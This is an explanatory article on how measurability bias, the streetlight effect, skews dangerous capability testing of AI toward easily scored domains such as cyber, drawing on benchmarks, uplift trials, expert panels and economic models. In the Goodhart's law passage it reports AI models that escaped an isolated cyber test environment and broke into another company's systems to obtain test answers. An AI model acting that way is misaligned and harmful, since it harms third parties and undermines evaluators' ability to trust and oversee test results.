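# Measurability bias and the streetlight effect in dangerous capability assessment

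## What is the streetlight effect in testing AI for dangerous capabilities?

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where looking is easiest rather than where the missing thing is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Critics apply the idea to dangerous capability assessment, which tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. Much of this testing concerns cyber attacks and biological weapons. The critics argue that these areas get so much work partly because testers can score the results cleanly, and that dangers that are hard to score, such as the slow manipulation of public opinion, get too little.

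### How testers assess a dangerous capability

Testers usually assess one class of danger, or risk domain, at a time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the domains that need assessing: cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge; psychological manipulation; deception; AI research and development; and unconstrained autonomy.

Three kinds of organisation test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own tests. Independent evaluators include METR, a non-profit that sets models realistic tasks to complete without human help. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, argues that the results do not combine into a single profile of a model,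 because each developer reports in its own way and many tests cover only one capability. As a result, nobody can compare a cyber score with a manipulation score to tell which danger is greater.

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, a model's skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Testers therefore start from a threat model, a stated causal path from a capability to a harm. The guide compares this path to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a given actor can bring about a given harm, and the rungs are the expertise, money, materials, access and staff the actor needs to get there. A model may supply only some of the rungs. For example, it can write propaganda without providing an audience that trusts the source, or explain uranium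 enrichment without providing centrifuges. A state weapons programme starts much higher on the ladder than a novice, so the same model can pose very different risks in their hands.

Testers cannot let anyone carry out every step of a harmful act, because that would cause the harm. So they measure a proxy, something that stands in for the thing of interest. Exam questions on virology can be a proxy for the ability to handle a virus, and a break-in on a simulated network can be one for a break-in on a real network.

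Many threat models depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. In a typical uplift study, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes it, researchers recruit non-experts to design attack plans, some with access to the model and some without. Specialists grade the plans, and the researchers compare the two groups' grades. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current evaluations for rarely measuring uplift, and says that when people do take part, they mostly judge a model's answers instead of working with it.

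CSIS reports two results that show how much a proxy can differ from the real task. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. A 153-participant trial of mid-2025 models tested actual laboratory work, which is much harder to grade than a written protocol, and found no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

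A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how the results of dangerous capability tests affect release decisions. The developer names its risk domains, sets a threshold in each, and applies safeguards or limits release when a model crosses it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the *Threshold Exceedance Framework* finds that developers' policies set broadly similar conditions. The model's help must enable non-experts to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the uplift must be material, meaning statistically significant and of meaningful size. OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves full treatment for "Tracked Categories", each with a plausible causal pathway to severe harm and its own threat model. Some of its "Research Categories" need more work "before they can be measured".

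A reassuring test result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. The *Singapore Consensus* points out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and some developers have said that their own tests could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safety measures could fail, notes that other priorities may override even an accurate result. It also lists a more basic failure, in which tests omit relevant abilities altogether. The streetlight argument is an attempt to explain which abilities testers are likely to omit.

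### The lost keys and the McNamara fallacy

The joke has been in print for about a century, and the early versions involve lost money rather than keys. The earliest version that O'Toole (2013) could find, reported in *Joke*, a post to a dialect researchers' mailing list, ran in the Boston Herald on 24 May 1924. Around midnight, a policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue but is searching the square because "the light's better up here". An earlier post in the same thread, also titled *Joke*, includes a 1932 version from the scouting magazine Boys' Life, in which a Mr Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill, and a 1945 version from a joke dictionary, in which a drunk looks for a lost quarter. The drunkenness may be a later addition, though a boys' magazine would have had reason to leave it out.

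Many retellings trace the joke to Nasreddin, a folklore figure shared by several countries and traditionally placed in the thirteenth century. In this version, Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark living room and looks for it in the yard, where there is more light. There is no proof that this version is older. O'Toole quotes it from a collection published in 1989 and cautions that the stories attached to Nasreddin have changed over time, so the tale may be newer than the character.

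In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan turned the joke, by then at least forty years old, into a warning about method. Kaplan told the story of a drunkard and a house key, and argued that "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the effort in the behavioural sciences and in the philosophy written about them. In *Methodology for the behavioral sciences* (1980), Kaplan looked back on the book and listed the drunkard's search among the common shortcomings it had identified, along with "the law of the instrument", by which a small boy with a hammer finds that everything needs pounding.

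Researchers in other fields have since used the idea to explain misdirected spending. In a Columbia Business School article, marketing professor Oded Netzer warns that firms can rely too much on online advertising because it is easier to track than television or print, whether or not it works better. The article also cites a study in which managers who saw sales and promotion data prioritized advertising over distribution and new products, although a dollar spent on the latter often returned more. Marketers can discover such a mistake because the returns on all the options are measured in money. Harms from AI have no such common unit, so misallocating effort among them would be harder to notice.

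The McNamara fallacy is closely related to the streetlight effect. The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich named it after Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Motor Company before serving as US Secretary of Defense during much of the Vietnam War. Yankelovich described four steps. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. They then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number. Next they presume that what they cannot easily measure is not very important, and finally they say that it does not exist. The usual example is the enemy body count in Vietnam, which American commanders used to measure progress because they could count the dead but not morale or political support. Yankelovich had seen the same habit at Ford. According to Jono's illustrated newsletter *The McNamara Fallacy*, the company received research on small cars, kept the demographic figures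 and threw out the more significant findings on what such cars meant to people.

Yankelovich wrote the four steps, but sources often give the wrong date. The blog post *Measurement Madness* (2017), for example, credits them to a 1972 text. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* traces them to an article in the 15 November 1971 issue of the magazine *Sales Management*, and Yankelovich had used the phrase in a speech to a marketing conference the month before.

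Kaplan warned about where researchers spend their effort. Yankelovich also warned about what people come to believe about the things they don't measure. Both problems have counterparts in AI testing.

### What the claim is

Measurability bias is the streetlight effect in dangerous capability assessment. Testers put more effort into risks that are easy to score than the size of those risks and the usefulness of the results justify. Suppose two risk domains have the same risk share, meaning that they account for equal parts of the total expected harm from AI, but only one breaks down into tasks whose success a tester can check quickly and without dispute, often by running a program. A critic who says the field has this bias predicts that the easily scored domain will get more coverage, whether measured in tests, questions, reports or money, and that the gap will be wider than the greater usefulness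 of its results can explain.

Without the second half of that prediction, the charge is unfair. A clear result can settle a decision that a murky one leaves open, so a sensible tester will lean towards crisp tasks to some degree. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, argues that the man in the joke is a fool because he knows he dropped the thing elsewhere, but that someone who does not know where it fell does well to begin in the light, "as long as you are prepared to move on to the dark alley later". AI testers are mostly in the second position, since nobody knows precisely how much of the total risk each danger accounts for. If cyber attack and manipulation carried equal risk and a month of cyber testing taught testers twice as much, some tilt towards cyber would make sense. Spending twenty months on cyber for every month on manipulation would still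 be hard to defend, because the twentieth month presumably teaches much less than the first.

The bias can enter at different points, and evidence for it at one point is not evidence for it at another.

Most critics are concerned with *bias between domains*, in which cyber attack gets more coverage than manipulation because it is easier to score. A count of published tests is directly relevant but cannot settle whether this bias exists, because heavy coverage of cyber could be a response to the danger. Developers train models most heavily on skills that are easy to validate, coding above all, and CSIS gives this as one reason why cyber threats have materialised sooner than others. A domain where results are easy to check may therefore be both easier to test and more dangerous at present.

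*Bias inside a domain* is bias toward the steps of an attack that are easier to test. According to a description quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's biological evaluations test for sensitive information across five stages of creating a threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A tester can spend an afternoon asking a model about troubleshooting a laboratory process, but watching people carry out the process takes a laboratory and much more time. A domain can therefore have hundreds of tests but very few on the step that stops most attackers.

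*Bias in decisions* concerns which evidence counts once testing is over. Requiring uplift to be statistically significant is a reasonable guard against false alarms, but only dangers that can be tested in a controlled comparison can meet that requirement. There is no threshold for an experienced analyst's worry or a pattern in incident reports to meet. A developer could fund manipulation research generously and still let only cyber and biology scores delay a release. Yankelovich's later steps apply to this kind of bias.

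### What the claim is not

People often confuse measurability bias with a different problem, in which a test fails to measure what it is meant to measure. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a clear example of this second problem. Suppose testers want to know whether a model can do vulnerability research, which means finding unknown flaws in software, but they build the test from flaws that others have already discovered. The test then measures how well the model exploits known flaws, not whether it can find new ones. This is a fault in a single test, and it can occur in any domain, including those that are hard to score. A questionnaire, for example, may be a very poor measure of manipulation. A cyber test may also measure exactly what it is meant to and still add to measurability bias, because its domain already has more tests than it needs. The two problems overlap when testers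 choose a weaker proxy because it is easier to score, as they might with known flaws, for which the answers already exist.

Measurability bias can also be confused with Goodhart's law, which Jono gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Vietnam, many officers believed that their colleagues inflated the body count because superiors cared about it. AI models can do something similar without any human intending it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained solutions to the test. Their scores on that test no longer meant much, although the break-in was itself strong evidence of cyber capability. Goodhart's law applies only where a measure exists and a person or model has a reason to raise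 it, whereas measurability bias does harm where no measure exists. Developers should keep test answers secret and build stronger isolation, but neither step directs any effort towards a domain that nobody is testing.

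## What makes one danger easy to score and another hard?

A danger is easy to score when its test has most of seven properties. Four of them concern grading. The test needs an agreed right answer, so that two competent graders would give the same mark. Feedback should be quick enough to affect a release decision, each run should be cheap enough to repeat on every new model, and a program should be able to grade the results. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei writes that similar features, such as objective truth and fast checking, make it easy to train AI to do a task.

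The remaining properties depend on the danger itself. A danger is easier to score when investigators can trace the harm to one model, when a safe and legal stand-in exists for the real act, and when people agree on what the concept means. Few would dispute what counts as breaking into a server, but many disagree about where persuasion becomes manipulation.

Four common kinds of test have these properties to very different degrees.

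### A capture-the-flag challenge

A capture-the-flag challenge is a hacking puzzle in which the designer hides a secret string, called the flag, in a computer system with a deliberate weakness. A player who exploits the weakness can read the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models, made from 40 challenges used in professional competitions.

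The model receives a short description of the goal, some files and a computer where it can run commands. In one challenge, the target is a login page protected by one-time passwords. The model gets a copy of the site's code containing a dummy flag, while the real flag is on a separate server. It runs a command, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. A program compares the answer with the real flag and records a 1 or a 0. For partial credit, the researchers also split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file leaks the password. They rate difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

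Running such a test is cheap. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, capped model spending at $3 per attempt, so their 1,435 attempts cost at most about $4,300 in model fees. Cost can still limit repetition. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) ran each model only three times on each challenge to save money.

A score of 1 means that the model produced the right string, or flag, but it may not have broken in to get it. Milner and colleagues examined the record of each attempt and found evidence of a real exploit behind only 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. In other cases the model found the flag exposed, worked it out by reasoning or reproduced it from training. Counting only flags backed by an observed attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. Matching strings could be fully automated, but a simple keyword search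 could not identify which flags came from real exploits, so the researchers used two AI judges and sent unclear cases to human experts.

### A multiple-choice knowledge test

Most of the work on a knowledge test comes before any model takes it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) contains 4,157 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. Because publishing truly hazardous knowledge would be dangerous, the questions cover material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is part of it. A program marks the answers against a key, so testing another model costs a small fraction of what it cost to write the questions.

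Testing a model on a set of questions produces a percentage. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, gives its model a score of 78.1% ± 2.3 percentage points on 1,273 biology questions. The margin depends almost entirely on the number of questions: 1.96 × √(0.781 × 0.219 / 1,273) ≈ 0.023. It measures how far the score might move if experts had written a different set of similar questions, not how much harm someone could do with the model's help.

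Percentages from different tests are not comparable. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a virology test in which each question has four to ten statements and the model gets credit only for selecting exactly the right set. Selecting statements at random would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. On a related test about human pathogens, every model in the report beat the human experts' score, but each expert had answered only some of the questions.

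### A randomised uplift trial

The 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cites shows what measuring uplift directly requires. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks resembling steps in making a virus, with a harmless virus as the stand-in.

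Laboratory instruments did most of the grading, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. People still had to decide what counted as success, and the researchers lowered one pass mark after the study ended, though before they knew which participants had used AI.

On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

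METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it occupied four people for more than a year. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four frontier models came out during the trial. Money may be the smaller obstacle. METR notes that one biology benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million, and argues that the main shortage is of people who can run such trials.

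When the real act is too dangerous to approximate in a laboratory, researchers can compare written plans instead, but the scores then depend on expert opinion. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, some participants plan an attack without the model one day and revise the plan with its help the next. This separates help with improving a plan from help with creating one. Experts who do not know which group wrote a plan rate its accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimate each step's chance of success from 0% to 100%.

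*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a trial run of its protocol that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies. It recommends describing in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than seeking a single verdict. Such a description could explain more than a success rate, but a developer would find it harder to compare with a release threshold.

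### An expert panel

A panel of experts can estimate a number for almost any danger. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cyber security specialists how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with an AI model's help. The specialists started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% for a group without AI. They then considered five capture-the-flag challenges in order of difficulty, and estimated the probability if each one were the hardest the model could solve.

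For each challenge, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The workshop took two hours. The organisers offered each expert $200, so fees for the nine who attended came to at most $1,800. Seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

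The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same evidence. For a challenge that had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the final estimates in one group were 55% to 60%, while both remaining estimates in the other were 33%. The group with the higher estimates reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The other group thought real malware development was much messier than a self-contained puzzle. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag challenges would not resolve this disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real steps of an attack.

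More detailed panels require much more work from their members. For a single ransomware scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked each of nine experts for 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values, for a total of 200 numbers per expert. These numbers are informed opinions, and there may never be an event that shows which expert was right.

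### Trying to score a diffuse harm

A diffuse harm builds up from many small effects on many people, rather than from a single event or model. Suppose people get used to accepting AI answers without looking for the evidence behind them, and slowly lose the ability to check what they are told. How could a tester measure how much one AI model contributed to that loss?

A capture-the-flag test needs an end state that a program can recognise. To test whether people check a model's answers, a tester could have the model give them some true and some false answers and record whether they open the sources. A program could count the clicks but couldn't score them, because there is no agreed right number. Someone who accepts a reliable answer without checking has saved time, and someone who opens every source may still misread them.

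Evaluators could give the model a multiple-choice test on how people judge evidence and what makes them stop checking, but a good teacher of source criticism would also score highly. More importantly, a model can cause the harm without knowing anything about manipulation. An accurate and helpful model might cause more of it than a poor one, because people would have fewer reasons to check. Evaluators could instead test the public every year to see whether scores fall. A fall would be worth knowing about, but social media, changes in schooling or any of a dozen AI products could have caused it, so this version fails on traceability.

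A randomised trial deals with that problem better than the other formats. Researchers could give one group an AI assistant for a year, keep another group away from AI, and then test how well both check claims. But detecting a small effect requires a very large trial. Suppose 60% of people can trace a claim to its source, and a year with the assistant reduces this to 58%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each group would need about 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.42) / 0.02² ≈ 9,500 people. A fall of two points a year would add up to a large change within a decade, but the trial would take a year to detect the first two points, and the model would be out of date by then.

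It is also hard to find a comparison group that AI doesn't affect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that search engines and online content increasingly expose people in such groups to AI. They can also use AI products outside study hours. Hong and colleagues could block AI on the computers they supplied, but nobody could block it throughout a year of ordinary life. Some of the harm would also reach people who never use AI, for instance if newspapers dismissed fact-checkers because readers had stopped caring. Both groups would suffer this loss equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. The trial also has no safe substitute for the harm it measures, since it can detect a lasting loss of ability only if some participants suffer one.

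An expert panel could produce a figure next week for a few thousand dollars, but deciding what the figure refers to is harder. Organisers would have to specify whether the ability to check means skill, habit or access to trustworthy sources, which population is losing it, by what date, and compared with what. Murray's panel had a specific crime and a starting probability, and two of its seven members still answered the wrong question. Organisers could impose a definition, but experts who rejected it would have reason to reject the resulting number too.

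On the seven properties, this harm compares with three others roughly as follows.

| Property | Cyber attack | Biological weapons | Persuasion in one conversation | Slow loss of the ability to check claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Yes, if the flag is the goal | Yes for exam questions, less so for plans | Partly: opinions move, but perhaps for good reasons | No: accepting an answer is often sensible |
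| Quick feedback | Usually minutes or hours | Minutes for questions, months for a laboratory trial | Minutes | Years |
| Low cost per run | Often a few dollars | Low for questions, high for a trial | Moderate: participants need paying | High: thousands of participants |
| Automatic grading | Yes | Yes for questions, partly for laboratory work | Yes, with a questionnaire | Partly |
| Harm traceable to one model | Often, through computer logs | Difficult | Yes, within an experiment | No |
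| Safe and legal stand-in | Yes: a simulated network | Partly: harmless organisms or written plans | Partly: low-stakes topics | No, for lasting effects |
| Undisputed concept | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |

Cyber attack is the easiest danger to score because real attacks happen on computers, and a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. Real attacks also leave records. After the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours, according to CSIS.

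Biology is a mixed case because its exam questions are nearly as easy to score as a cyber challenge, but its laboratory work is slow and expensive to test. Even a real attack might not show how much AI contributed. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests that the first offenders would probably be people who could almost have succeeded without AI, which would make it hard to prove that AI's help was decisive.

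Persuasion is easier to test than people tend to think, because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model. It is harder to decide which changes of opinion count as harm.

### What 210 safety benchmarks record

Most published safety tests use the simplest kind of score, the share of results that fall into one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., January 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, relied mainly or entirely on this kind of score.

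The researchers searched preprints and papers from major AI, language-processing and ethics conferences for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They removed irrelevant papers by hand and classified the rest in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

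The sample was not random, and the researchers advise treating their exact counts as indications of a trend. They also defined safety broadly enough to include offensive language and unfair treatment of social groups, so the 79% describes AI safety benchmarks in general. The share among dangerous capability tests could be higher or lower. Still, the review supports part of the streetlight argument. The researchers say current benchmarks rely mostly on prepared prompts "optimized for ease of measurement", and 170 of the 210 benchmarks tested for known risks in predetermined ways.

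Pass-or-fail scores leave out severity because they count every failure equally. If two models each give 2 harmful answers out of 100, both score 98%, even if one insults the user twice and the other twice gives usable help with a weapon. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Accounting for severity makes a test somewhat less convenient to score. For a demonstration test on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. An AI grader then rated the quality of the models' responses. Its ratings exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30 items, and differed mainly where the expert saw a meaning beyond the literal words.

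Yu and colleagues propose estimating expected harm as *B* × *C* × *S*, where *B* is the failure rate on the benchmark, *C* reflects how often the relevant situation arises and leads to consequences in real use, and *S* is the severity of each resulting harm. In their copyright example, they combine a failure rate of 0.6% with estimates that about 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round a model's safeguards and that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action. For a platform with 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of about $31,600, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year.

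The calculation is possible because courts award damages for copyright infringement. Nobody has a comparable monetary estimate for a population's declining ability to check claims, so *S* is unknown. *B* is also unknown, because a model could contribute to the decline without giving any answer that a grader would mark as a failure.

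## Why would testers drift towards what is easy to score?

Testers could drift towards easily scored dangers without anyone deciding those dangers matter most. Economists have described two ways this might happen: people copy an approach that already works, and they neglect tasks that nobody rewards. The evidence for both comes from outside AI, so they are plausible but unproven in AI testing. Developers' own documents do show a further pressure to retest each new model quickly.

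### How a decent option can end a search

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024; working paper, revised June 2025) presents a mathematical model in which rational agents with accurate information search too narrowly. A group of agents chooses among projects of low, medium or high value. The agents know how common each value is, but not the value of any particular project.

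In each of two periods, the agents take turns to pick a project and earn its value. They can see what earlier agents picked, but everyone learns the values of those projects only at the end of the period. Any number of agents can pick the same project and each earns its full value, so the agents affect one another only through the information they produce.

Take five agents and five projects. A project is worth 0 with probability 0.6, 6 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.1. At the start all five projects look the same, so an agent loses nothing by picking one that nobody else has tried, and doing so gives everyone more to go on in the second period. The agents therefore try all five. In the first period each expects to earn:

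0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8

In the second period they all move to the best project they have found. The chance that at least one of the five has high value is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The chance that all five have low value is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, which leaves a chance of about 0.51 that the best has medium value. Each agent's expected earnings in the second period are therefore 0.51 × 6 + 0.41 × 20 ≈ 11.3, for a total of about 15.1 over the two periods.

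Now suppose everyone learns before the start that one project is worth 6. An agent who picks it twice earns 12. An agent who first tries an unknown project expects 3.8 instead of 6, a loss of 2.2. This agent can return to the known project in the second period, so exploring helps only if it uncovers a project worth 20. That is a 10% chance of gaining 14, or 1.4 on average. Exploring therefore lowers the agent's expected total by 0.8, so nobody does it. Every agent earns 12, and the chance of finding a high-value project is zero.

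None of the agents is making a mistake, because an agent who explored alone would lose 0.8. The other four would each gain 1.4 on average from the result, or 5.6 in total. Someone directing the whole group would send four agents to the four unknown projects, and the group would then expect to earn about 75 instead of 60.

The paper's formulas give these results for each kind of early information:

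| What everyone learns at the start | Expected earnings per agent | Chance of finding a high-value project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.1 | 41% |
| One project has low value | 13.8 | 34% |
| One project has medium value | 12 | 0% |
| One project has high value | 40 | 100% |

Bad news does less damage than fairly good news, because agents who learn of a worthless project avoid it and search the rest.

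If medium projects stay at 30%, the group in this example does worse with the information than without it only when the chance of a high-value project is between about 6% and 12%. Above that range, exploring is worthwhile for an agent. Below it, high-value projects are so rare that the known project is a better choice than a blind search. Because the range is so narrow, there is reason to be cautious about applying the model to any particular field.

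Competition also weakens the effect. If only three of the five agents can profit from the same project, the other two must look elsewhere, and the chance of finding a high-value project rises from zero to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If only one can profit, four look elsewhere and the chance is 34%, the same as if the known project had been worthless.

### Gems behind mountains

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment in December 2024. The 180 participants were university students, and they played in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, in rising order of value. At the start of some rounds, the researchers showed everyone what one mountain contained.

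Showing a group a ruby reduced its earnings by about 5%, compared with showing it nothing. In rounds that had a diamond, it also reduced the chance of finding the diamond by 56 percentage points. Groups that started with no information found the diamond every time, while groups that had seen a ruby found it in 46% of rounds. Seeing the ruby raised a group's earnings by about €4.80 in the first period, then cut them by about €8 in the second.

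People herded less than the model predicts. Its rational agents would never explore after seeing a ruby, but participants still explored 45% of the hidden mountains, compared with 83% when they had no information. Participants more willing to take risks were more likely to pass up the ruby.

When only three players could profit from the same mountain, a ruby no longer significantly reduced earnings. It still cut the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though this was not significant at the 5% level. When only one player could profit, the effect on exploration and discovery disappeared. Each version had only 120 rounds, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

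### Genes that humans share with mice

Scientists looking for the genetic causes of disease face a similar choice. They can keep studying a gene that looks promising or try one of more than 19,000 others. Hoelzemann and colleagues give the example of Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of one type of cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. They did not identify the real cause, a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, an inherited colon disorder, early studies found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

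To see whether this pattern is general, the economists used a database that scores the evidence linking genes to diseases. They collected data on 5,519 diseases from 1980 to 2019, classed each link as low, medium or high in value, and grouped the diseases by the best link scientists had found by 2000. According to the paper's abstract, diseases whose best early link was of medium value were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than those with only low-value links.

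The paper's results for the full sample are smaller, with a difference of 10.5 points and a delay of 1.7 years, although the introduction gives the delay as 2.8 years. A difference of about 16 points appears only among the quarter of diseases that the fewest scientists studied, so the 10.5-point figure is the better guide to diseases in general.

This simple comparison can mislead, because some diseases with a medium early find may have no high-value gene to discover. The economists therefore looked for an instrumental variable, something that affected which genes scientists found early but had no other bearing on later breakthroughs. They used laboratory mice. Human genes that have a counterpart in mice are cheaper to study, and they appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier on average. The share of these genes with medium value varies by disease. It is 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease but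 only 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The higher the share, the more likely scientists are to find a medium-value gene early, because they start with the genes that are cheap to study.

With this method, a medium early find reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 60 points. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10.5 points, because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. It also relies on the assumption that a disease's share of medium mouse genes is unrelated to whether it has a high-value gene waiting to be found. In a separate check, the economists found that among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, those with a medium early find took longer to reach it.

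Scientists studied the mouse genes sooner because the work was cheaper, which is also direct evidence that convenience influences what researchers study. AI testers might similarly begin with dangers that a program can grade.

The genetics data are weaker evidence than the experiment that competition helps. Among the quarter of diseases with the most scientists, a medium early find made breakthroughs only 4 points less likely, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. But the margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the true effect could also be large.

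### How far the model applies to AI testing

In AI testing, the payoff is a test whose result a developer can publish or act on. The known medium project would be something like a capture-the-flag challenge, which testers already know how to build and score. A good test for manipulation would be an unknown project. A team might spend two years on one and fail, but if it succeeded, every developer could copy the method. Each team might then reasonably choose to build another cyber benchmark, even though all of them would benefit if someone tried something new.

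The model could explain why testers stay with a format, but not why they chose it. Its agents prefer the medium project because they already know its value, regardless of how hard that was to learn. Ease of scoring would have to explain why testers had good cyber tests early on, just as low cost explains why scientists studied mouse genes first.

AI testers also know less than the agents in Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, who learn a project's true value as soon as anyone tries it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many benchmarks do not accurately measure the capability they claim to assess. A test that appears to have medium value may therefore have low value. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that imprecise or biased data could strengthen the streetlight effect, but they did not test this.

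Another difference is that in the model, society's gains and losses are simply those of the agents. A cyber benchmark may bring its builders citations, or satisfy a release checklist, long after it has ceased to provide much information about risk. Testers could therefore crowd into cyber even if one tester's exploration did not benefit others.

In the model, competition weakens the effect because a project loses value as more people choose it. The race to release AI models doesn't create this kind of competition between developers, who lose nothing by running the same cyber test and may gain if governments and customers can compare their scores. Academic researchers face more of it, because a fifth similar benchmark will probably attract less attention than the first. Even so, the penalty may be modest. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite research in which projects beaten to a finding still received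 about 79% as many citations as those that reached it first.

Unlike the model's agents, testers can talk to one another, and a funder or government institute can pay some of them to explore. It is an open question whether they herd without such help. In genetics, exploration of new genes for a disease fell by 24%, relative to its average, after scientists found a medium-value gene. Checking for the same pattern in AI testing would require a record of when each team began to work on each danger.

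### Rewards for work that can be measured

Testers also answer to employers, funders and journals, which reward some kinds of work more than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. In one of their examples, teachers should teach basic skills as well as curiosity, creative thinking and communication, but standard exams measure only the basic skills. If the school pays teachers by exam results, they have a reason to spend less time on the rest.

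Suppose a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. A bonus for the measured task increases effort on it, but may take effort away from the other. In the model, whether the employer should pay any bonus depends on the sign of:

*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. *k* is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. If *B*₁ is 3, *B*₂ is 8 and *k* is 0.5, the result is 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. The employer should then pay no bonus, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

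Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a case in which an hour of either task takes the same effort. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. This assumes that people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks, unless one of them earns a bonus.

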